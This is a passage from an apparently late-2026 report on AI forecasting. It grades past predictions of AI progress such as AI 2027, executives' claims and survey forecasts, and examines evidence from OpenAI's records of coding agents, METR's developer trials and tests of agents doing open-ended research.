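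| The group's August model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and to learn from the results. It is a separate skill from coding, and in the group's models it is the last big obstacle to automating AI research.

The six methods agree to within about 18 months, but this is only limited reassurance because they share most of their evidence. Nearly all depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about its own staff and work. If Anthropic's employees overrate how much AI helps them, or if METR gave AI too much of the credit, several of these dates would shift together.

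The February date is the least reliable. The August model runs many simulated futures with different assumptions, and even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7 speedup by November 2026 at less than 4%. So out of 1,000 runs, fewer than 40 match what METR reported. The group discarded the others and checked when the remaining runs reached a SAR.

That is a sensible procedure if the model has the right structure and only its settings were wrong. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability also suggests that the model is missing something, in which case the surviving runs reached the right speedup for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no strong conclusion. They also say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main result.

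A forecast of a SAR will be hard to score, too, because no company will actually choose between its AI and the world's best researchers working without AI. People could agree on every benchmark result in December 2027 and still argue about whether a SAR exists.

### What the developers say

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, in the middle of the forecast period. It has stated no probability for this target, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors. Anthropic has said that, if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. This is close to the central projection of 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, for the 80% horizon in December 2027. If progress follows the slowest trend, Anthropic's condition will not have been met.

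According to *2027*, a post on The Random Archivist's personal blog, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that he expected AI to speed up the company's progress further over the next 12 months, but he gave no figure.

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, interprets "powerful AI" as AI that can, among other things, fully or almost fully automate AI research. It suggests declaring the forecast wrong if no such AI exists by July 2027, and gives the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

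The same post credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but calls the lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate. A company that expects to automate research by early 2027 must also expect something specific by mid-2026, and publishing that expectation would have let everyone check its progress sooner.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey whose questions were all fixed in advance is the fairest test of short-range forecasting. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran one around the end of 2024, asking 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. They were fairly junior, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

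The forecasts were almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks, FrontierMath and RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which the supplied code scores 0 and a human expert scores 1. The forecasts were too low for Cybench, which uses problems from hacking competitions, and for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs.

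Percentage points are a poor measure of these errors, for the same reasons that percentages are hard to extrapolate. Measured in log odds, the forecasters expected about half the progress that models made on Cybench and about three quarters of it on OSWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected twice as much progress as models made, counting from the score OpenAI's o3 had reached when it was announced.

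Epoch AI was puzzled by the SWE-bench result and doubted that faulty questions were to blame. OpenAI's audit, published two months after the survey's forecasts came due, suggests they probably were. It found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. That is 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model working honestly might score at most about 84%. Since the best score was 80.9%, the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark rather than the models.

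Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

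Forecasters were furthest off on revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 did worse. Benjamin Todd joined FRI's panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own answers and other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the outcome most. AI experts did better but were still too low.

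He had expected the best model to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on the main part of FrontierMath, which is easier than Tier 4. The best model had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and the top score reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. The best model had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

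AI Digest's forecasters got FrontierMath right at the start of 2025. Oddly, Todd's forecast eight months later was much too low. He predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had for the end of 2025. He explains that it was unclear in 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

Todd says most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview passed that in April. He predicted six hours. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion, which covered all frontier companies, may turn out too high.

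METR's own staff forecast time horizons better. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the record 50% horizon was under three hours, a dozen of them gave an average 68% chance that the record would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. Ten of them gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave a chance of around 40% that METR would have no comparable number to report by then because it lacked long enough tasks. Mythos Preview passed 16 hours within months, and METR then ran out of long enough tasks.

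Cotra's forecast shows that a good record doesn't guarantee accuracy. She came third out of 421 in AI Digest's survey for 2025. For the end of 2026, her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A few weeks later she withdrew the forecast and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

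She traces the error to assuming two doublings a year, a rule of thumb she had absorbed from the long-run trend. The trend since 2024 would have given her 43 hours, and the trend for 2025 alone 54. Her retraction is also a forecast, because METR's old tasks ran out before they could settle the question, and nobody can say yet that she was wrong.

### The scores together

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
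|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: 1.1 by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench: 62% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld: 60% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
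| Revenue of three developers: $16 billion by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem: 2% by end of 2025 | About end of 2024 | About 0.6% | Too high by a factor of 3 |
| Todd, FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | From August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | At least 62 points too low |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro: 23% by end of 2026 | From August 2025 | 53% by end of 2025 | At least 30 points too low |
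| METR staff, 50% horizon above 16 hours by end of 2026: 68% likely | Late 2025 | Above 16 hours by spring 2026 | Right side of even odds |
| Cotra, 50% horizon: 24 hours at end of 2026 | January 2026 | Above 16 hours by spring 2026 | Open, probably too low |
| *AI 2027*, leading developer's revenue: $38 billion in September 2026 | April 2025 | About $65 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| Amodei, AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 2025 | About 80% at Anthropic in mid-2026 | Too early |

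Mathematics doesn't fit in the table because its forecasts were long-range. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation may take years. In November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000.

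If either proof stands, the median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late, on a question settled in less than two years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a detailed story about the following few years in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. A story this detailed will certainly be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail. The story's overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication, the writers' median forecasts were somewhat later than the story's timing.

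It is easier to grade than most scenarios because it gives numbers and dates, and several people have done so:

- *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found in September 2025 that reality was about a month behind. These were the easiest predictions to verify.
- A later grading by the writers put reality at 65% of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that AI's measured help with research was only 17% of what they had predicted by then, and that benchmarks and data centres had pulled up the average.
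- In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%.
- In November, after METR's report, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

In less than a year, the scenario's central claim, that AI would speed up AI research, went from its worst prediction to one that actual progress had exceeded. Part of that change came from new progress, and part came from new information about earlier progress inside Anthropic. The overall percentage was never very informative, because it averages areas moving at different speeds. A scenario can be 80% on schedule because everything is slightly late, or because revenue is early and research is very late.

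The August grading also lists clear misses. The scenario predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and put computing power first, but it had done neither. The leading developers were less secure than the scenario predicted. The survey that the writers had chosen to track public concern about AI showed no increase. They call this their biggest predictive error, though they also wonder if they chose the wrong survey. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticizes METR's extrapolations and applies the same criticism to the scenario's task lengths.

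The writers' own dates moved a lot in the meantime. In December 2025 a new version of their model put fully automated coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because they had changed how they modelled AI's effect on research. Lifland's median was then mid-2032, with a 10% chance of it happening by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it happening after 2085. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for a closely related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the whole group expected the stronger SAR milestone in 2027.

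Within 12 months, the median date moved years later and then back again. Lifland's full range would have been a better guide than the medians alone, since it always included 2027.

### Executives' predictions

In the best-known miss, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. He also said that by about March 2026 "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% prediction as missed.

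How far off the prediction was depends on whose code he meant. It wasn't close for all the code in the world. At Anthropic, where it was most likely to come true, Claude was writing about 80% of the code by mid-2026, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). Even on the most generous reading, then, the prediction was off by most of a year. The second part of the prediction can't be wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

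Even if Amodei's prediction had been correct, the share of code written by AI wouldn't have shown how much of the work AI was doing. Redwood Research notes that around the time of his deadline, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet the staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in 2024 that the systems of the day would look laughably bad within a year. The 50% horizon grew at least tenfold between GPT-4o, one of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Lightcap was right if a tenfold difference is enough to make the older model look laughably bad. But people kept using GPT-4o for everyday questions, and he never said how to judge his forecast.

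Todd finds that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. His rule is to read "in six months" as six to 18 months. The ledger's record looks much worse. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's claim, years earlier, that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

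The two verdicts differ mainly because they cover different predictions. The ledger collects the "loudest" ones, which stand out because they are extreme. Todd's essay is about how everyone had underestimated AI, and he looked mostly at numerical questions over 18 months in which AI did unusually well.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on the real world?

A popular view is that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects in the real world. Some evidence from before the current boom supports this. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

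The newer results fit only half of this. Benchmark forecasts did tend to be too low, but so did forecasts of revenue, which is a real-world measure. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The forecasts that were too high were mostly about how people and institutions would react, such as how worried the public would be, what the Chinese government would do, and how soon an employer would hand over a whole job to AI. Forecasters were too low mostly on quantities that were already growing exponentially, because they assumed the growth would soon slow. This distinction fits the recent cases better than one between benchmarks and the real world, but it was easy to find in hindsight and nobody has tested it on new cases.

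Experts don't always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the predictions six years later, after ChatGPT came out, and judged them "just right" overall.

AI Digest's survey gives the least selective count for 2025. The median forecast was about right on two of its seven numerical questions, too low on three and too high on two, which is a mild tendency to aim low. The forecasts for 2026 missed by more, and nearly all the misses were on the low side, but they probably don't reflect many separate mistakes. Anyone who expected the pace since 2024 to slow was bound to forecast too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and revenue. Ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information about a forecaster's typical bias as two independent questions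 would.

The people whose forecasts were too low in 2025 have already corrected for it, so simply moving the new forecasts earlier would be a mistake. Wiblin describes how moods swung from gloom in October 2025 to excitement two months later, although the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising steadily since September 2024. He had recorded a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, and by the time he published it they were getting shorter again. Zvi suspects that many of this November's revisions make up for revisions people should have made months earlier.

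Forecasters can also be wrong about which tasks improve. Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he found that it was around 20 times as long, while on typical tasks inside AI companies it was only a third to half as long as on METR's. A forecast for late 2027 would therefore need separate numbers for these two kinds of task.

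### AI models as forecasters

AI models have recently become good forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) notes that people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. That forecast has held up well. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

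*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question in a direct contest. That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Most questions in these contests are about whether some event in the news will happen within a few months. Forecasting AI progress over 18 months is different, and many of the useful questions are conditional, such as how far the horizon will grow if the leading developers pause for three months. About a year ago, FRI found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers are working on a newer test.

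Models have done badly at predicting scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026) tested six models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, on questions drawn from 4,760 published results in eight sciences. No model scored above 53% on whether an advance would happen by a certain date, while always answering no would have scored 57%. When the models were asked when an advance would come, GPT-5.4's predicted dates were on average nine and a half months too late, and those of the older GPT-4o were three years too late.

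The lateness is partly an effect of the test, which included only advances published by March 2026. A reasonable forecast might be that a discovery will take one year or five, but it will look too cautious if the test includes only discoveries that took one. This selection can't explain the poor answers about whether an advance would happen, although the best forecasting systems also search the news and combine several models, which probably helps.

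The Random Archivist, a blogger who expects AI to begin building smarter versions of itself in 2027, asked OpenAI's Astra to estimate when this will happen, then had Claude check the work. Both models were more cautious than the blogger. One informal exchange is very weak evidence, and a model's forecast can also rest on outdated information. The training data of GPT-6.2 Astra ends in May 2026, before METR's first visit to Anthropic, so its forecasts don't account for that visit or other later events unless it looks them up.

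## What records of real work show about successive models

Most forecasts that people have been able to score are about benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark. Developers also see how their models do on real work from their own staff. OpenAI published records of this in September and November 2026, and Google published a smaller set. The same models look much weaker in these records than on METR's chart.

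### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers give much of their daily work to coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them write and run code. To measure how often the agents succeed, OpenAI has another AI system review the sessions. According to OpenAI's September report, this classifier looks for a ground truth outcome, meaning evidence of how the task turned out. The report leaves out tasks whose outcome stayed uncertain and groups the rest by how long a person would probably have needed. These times are estimates, since nobody also does the tasks by hand to time them.

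The November update changed the method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9× |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6× |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

Success without intervention is a strict standard. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that were still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of their successes, and their total success rate would be above 70%. This estimate is rough because people probably step in less often now and the two reports used different methods.

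The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. The highest and lowest figures below cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Other figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

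| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

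The top and bottom rows differ by 54 points, more than twice the 23 points that agents gained between March and October on tasks of two to four hours. The kind of task may predict whether an agent will succeed better than the age of the model does.

### Better models or different tasks?

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of better models. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the work and coding the rest, the overall rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 47%, even though no model has improved. That 11-point rise is nearly half the gain OpenAI measured on the shorter tasks.

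Some evidence suggests that this happened. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, OpenAI had seen notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents now succeed most often. But its researchers had also begun to delegate higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. The company could largely settle the question by publishing the rise in success rate separately for each kind of work.

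Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. Some of that work went into extra tasks. Where researchers set several agents on the same task or let one run for longer, part of the higher success rate comes from the extra agent work rather than from a better model.

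The classifier can make mistakes too. TechRadar notes that seemingly complete work can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to fix. If the classifier misses the same share of these errors every month, the success rates are too high but the trend is about right. If newer models make errors that are harder to spot, the trend is too steep.

None of this makes it likely that the models stopped improving. In a small poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, and people who have reorganised their work around a tool will be reluctant to lose it. The result is still some evidence of improvement, because the alternative included a human colleague.

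OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, staff who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in later stages of training and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas behind both models. These are a few people's recollections, but they describe where research ideas come from, which success rates on delegated tasks hardly measure.

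### Minutes instead of hours

In his essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* (also titled *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*), the technologist Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark charts badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a similar chart that the company published with Gemini 4 Argon. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has released less detail. He also calls Anthropic irresponsible for making METR redact its most compelling evidence.

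Naam then converts the models' ECI scores into 80% time horizons on METR's scale. The result for OpenAI is about nine hours, 33 times as long as the company's own figure, and the result for Google is about six hours, 41 times as long as its figure. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long by the same standard.

A 33-fold gap might only mean a delay. It equals about five doublings, so if real-work horizons doubled every 131 days, METR's central rate, they would reach today's benchmark level in 22 months. Naam accepts the arithmetic but denies that real-work horizons are growing that fast. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening. Google has published figures for only one period, so this part of his case depends on OpenAI's figures alone.

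He therefore makes one claim about how long real tasks can be and a second, which matters more for 2028, about how fast that length is growing.

### Why the 80% horizon can barely move while models improve

METR's curve of success against task length can be drawn through OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the groups' midpoints on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success in March but cut them by only 37% in October, so the curve had become flatter.

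When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, tasks must be much shorter to reach an 80% success rate than a 50% one. In October, the odds of success on a 2.8-hour task were 0.85, and an 80% success rate needs odds of 4. Each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.6, so reaching 80% takes 3.4 halvings, which shortens the task to 16 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
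|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon doubled every five months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in almost 19 months. Both horizons come from the same four success rates. Someone who looked only at the 80% horizon would conclude that little had changed, although agents had become nearly three times as likely to finish a task of four to eight hours.

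(The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he adjusted for faulty tasks and this calculation doesn't. Two groups of long tasks are also a thin basis for an estimate about short ones.)

The 80% figure is fragile as well. If the October success rate on the shorter group had been 44% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been nine minutes, and at 48% it would have been 26 minutes. The 50% horizon would have ranged only from 1.8 to 2.6 hours. Because the 80% estimate nearly triples with a difference of four percentage points, it is a poor basis for a claim about growth over four months.

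The benchmark trend provides a check on both rows. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or about 9.6 points in seven months. If horizons double with every five points, they should have grown 3.8-fold in that time. Naam is right about the direction, but on OpenAI's tasks the 50% horizon fell only somewhat short of that growth, while the 80% horizon fell far short.

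METR's own tasks show a similar pattern. The 80% horizon had stalled when Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but Claude Mythos Preview's was about nine times as long, so a horizon that is flat for half a year can still rise quickly afterwards.

OpenAI's curve also can't go on flattening for long. If the log odds in both groups kept rising at the pace of March to October, agents would succeed at about 87% of the tasks in each by December 2027, and after that they would do better on long tasks than on short ones, which makes little sense. The 80% horizon that month would be at least several hours, whereas extending its own slow growth gives less than half an hour. The same records support both projections, so they can't yet show how reliable agents will be at the start of the forecast period.

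### Tasks that nobody could have done

The more hopeful projection assumes that agents can reach 87%, and they can't if too many of the requests are faulty. A researcher may describe a task badly, ask for something impossible or give the agent a tool that breaks. METR removes such tasks from its set when it finds them, but nobody removes them from real work.

If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Counting only the possible tasks raises the 80% horizon in the October calculation from 16 minutes to 26. If one task in five is impossible, no agent can get above 80% overall, and the corrected horizon is 44 minutes.

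Naam's 16 minutes already includes a correction of this kind, and he says that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. That is true of the level, since even 44 minutes would be only a twelfth of the nine hours he derives from the ECI. The uncertainty matters more for growth, because faulty tasks hold down the 80% horizon more as models improve. Most failures are at first the model's own, but the faulty tasks cause failures that a better model can't avoid, and these make up a growing share of those that remain.

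The uncorrected rate may be more useful to employers, because their staff will keep giving unclear instructions, but it is a misleading way to compare models.

### Whose minutes?

An hour in METR's data isn't necessarily the same amount of work as an hour in OpenAI's. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people who knew the field but not the project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows both can be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that human is a researcher who knows the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors up to two hours and 40 minutes.

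Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1. He in effect does the same division when he says that the gaps are "not a mere ten-fold". He also acknowledges that METR knew about the difference and that *AI 2027* had warned readers of it. *AI 2027* defined its task lengths on METR's scale, so part of what he calls an overestimate is a difference in units.

The most generous corrections assume that one task in five is impossible and that speed differs tenfold. Together they raise the 16-minute figure to about seven hours, which closes most of the gap, but nobody has shown that either correction is that large. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for typical tasks inside AI companies, a third to half of METR's 50% horizon, falls between those two figures.

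So Naam's first claim holds in a weaker form. Both companies' records support METR's own warning that its horizons don't carry over to an employee's usual work, and the 80% standard is the sensible one for anyone who can't check every result. It is still unknown how much of the 33-fold gap reflects weaker performance rather than different units and worse instructions. There is less evidence for his second claim. The flat curve and the faulty tasks would both affect growth, though a constant difference in working speed wouldn't.

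### Research without a clear specification

Even in OpenAI's records, someone had decided that the tasks were worth doing. Choosing what to do is harder, as METR also found with its judgment tasks. A team based at Princeton, with co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested this more directly with real research questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the test worked.

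The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down each paper's main research questions. It gave agents the questions, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power, and six days to produce a paper. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results. Because their papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up.

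The reviewers rejected both papers outright. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents had quickly abandoned those directions after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their credit unspent, although the team had encouraged them to use it. When an AI reviewer raised many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of trying something else.

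Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But several of the failures don't depend on the reviewers' taste. Anyone can see from the logs that an agent left half its budget unused or ignored a length limit.

The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the verdict may not hold for them. A better harness could also fix some faults, such as the failure to spend the budget, without a new model. Poor judgment about which results deserve another week of work is probably harder to fix that way.

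### METR's developer trials

A randomised trial gives better evidence than a company's records, because chance decides which tasks are done with AI. In early 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. The developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

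For a while this was the best evidence about AI's effect on skilled programmers, but it concerned the models of early 2025. METR then ran a follow-up, and within about a year the apparent effect had changed direction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says the new data suggest a material speedup from more recent models.

METR doesn't put much trust in the size of the new effect. Some developers declined to take part because they expected to work faster with AI and didn't want to give it up. Others took part but withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six. Using AI would save two hours out of ten, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures no speedup.

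Timing tasks one by one can also understate the benefit of AI when people work on several tasks at once. Someone who needs two hours for each of three tasks without AI would take six hours in total. With AI, they might start three agents at noon and finish all three tasks at three o'clock. A trial that times each task separately would record three hours per task, a 50% slowdown, even though the person finished the work in half the time.

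Both problems get worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without AI and each person will run more agents. METR's trial design worked for models that helped little but became unreliable with the next models. It is also hard to measure how much these successors improved on the models of early 2025, because selection affected the two trials to different degrees.

METR has responded by looking into alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which is similar to what OpenAI does with its classifier. Transcript analysis doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it has no comparison group, so someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

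### From experiment to publication

Trials also take time to organise, run and write up. One randomised trial, which ran in mid-2025 and was published in February 2026, tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience carry out biological procedures. The number of people who completed the whole workflow did not differ significantly between those who had AI and those who had only the internet.

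The results were published seven or eight months after the experiment. If time horizons double every 131 days, they more than tripled in that time, so the results were already out of date when they appeared.

The models in the laboratory trial were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Citing the trial today as evidence about current models is like citing a test of GPT-6.2 Astra in June 2028, when that model will be about as old, as evidence about the models of that time.

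One trial can't establish a typical lag, and the range is clearly wide. OpenAI's November report came out one month after the last day it covers. OpenAI could publish this quickly because it was analysing records it already had, with its own software, and didn't have to recruit anybody. But it also chose the method and supplied the product. Anyone forecasting 12 to 18 months ahead therefore gets the quickest evidence from the people with the most to gain from it, and the best-controlled evidence may describe models that nobody uses any more.

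### Which findings expire

A finding that AI fails at something applies to the models tested, with the harness and budget they had. The 19% slowdown was true in early 2025, but we can infer very little from it about GPT-6.2 Astra. The same limit applies to OpenAI's 46%, Naam's 16 minutes and the rejection of the two agent-written papers.

Evidence that a model succeeded at a task stays useful for longer than evidence that it failed, because an old failure doesn't limit what later models can do. If an agent could finish a certain kind of four-hour task in October 2026, its successors can probably finish it too, unless the developer adds a safeguard that blocks the request or trains them in a way that makes them worse at it. Old successes therefore give a rough minimum for what new models can do.

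Findings about people and methods don't depend on one model. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points. People may well overestimate newer models less, but the trial is still a good reason to doubt any speedup estimate based only on asking staff, including the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's polls. The selection problems in the follow-up will also affect any later trial in which people must give up a tool they like.

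The laboratory result is harder to classify, because it depends on both the model and the novice. A successor might give much better instructions, and the result would no longer hold. Or the novices might have failed because they lacked hands-on practice, in which case better instructions would change little. Higher benchmark scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models. If it took as long as the first, a trial that started in December 2026 would produce results in the summer of 2027, before the forecast period begins.

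## How to judge a model against its successors

Running an old test again on a newer model is the obvious way to replace an expired finding. But the second run often differs from the first in more than the model. The tools may have improved, the budget may have grown, or the new model may have seen some of the answers in training. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Decide what the comparison is for. A law firm that is thinking of switching models needs different tests from a government office that wants to know whether a model has become dangerous.
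2. Pick tasks that both models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong.
3. Give both models the same harness and the same budget of money and time. If a developer built the harness for one of them, run both models in that harness and both in a neutral one.
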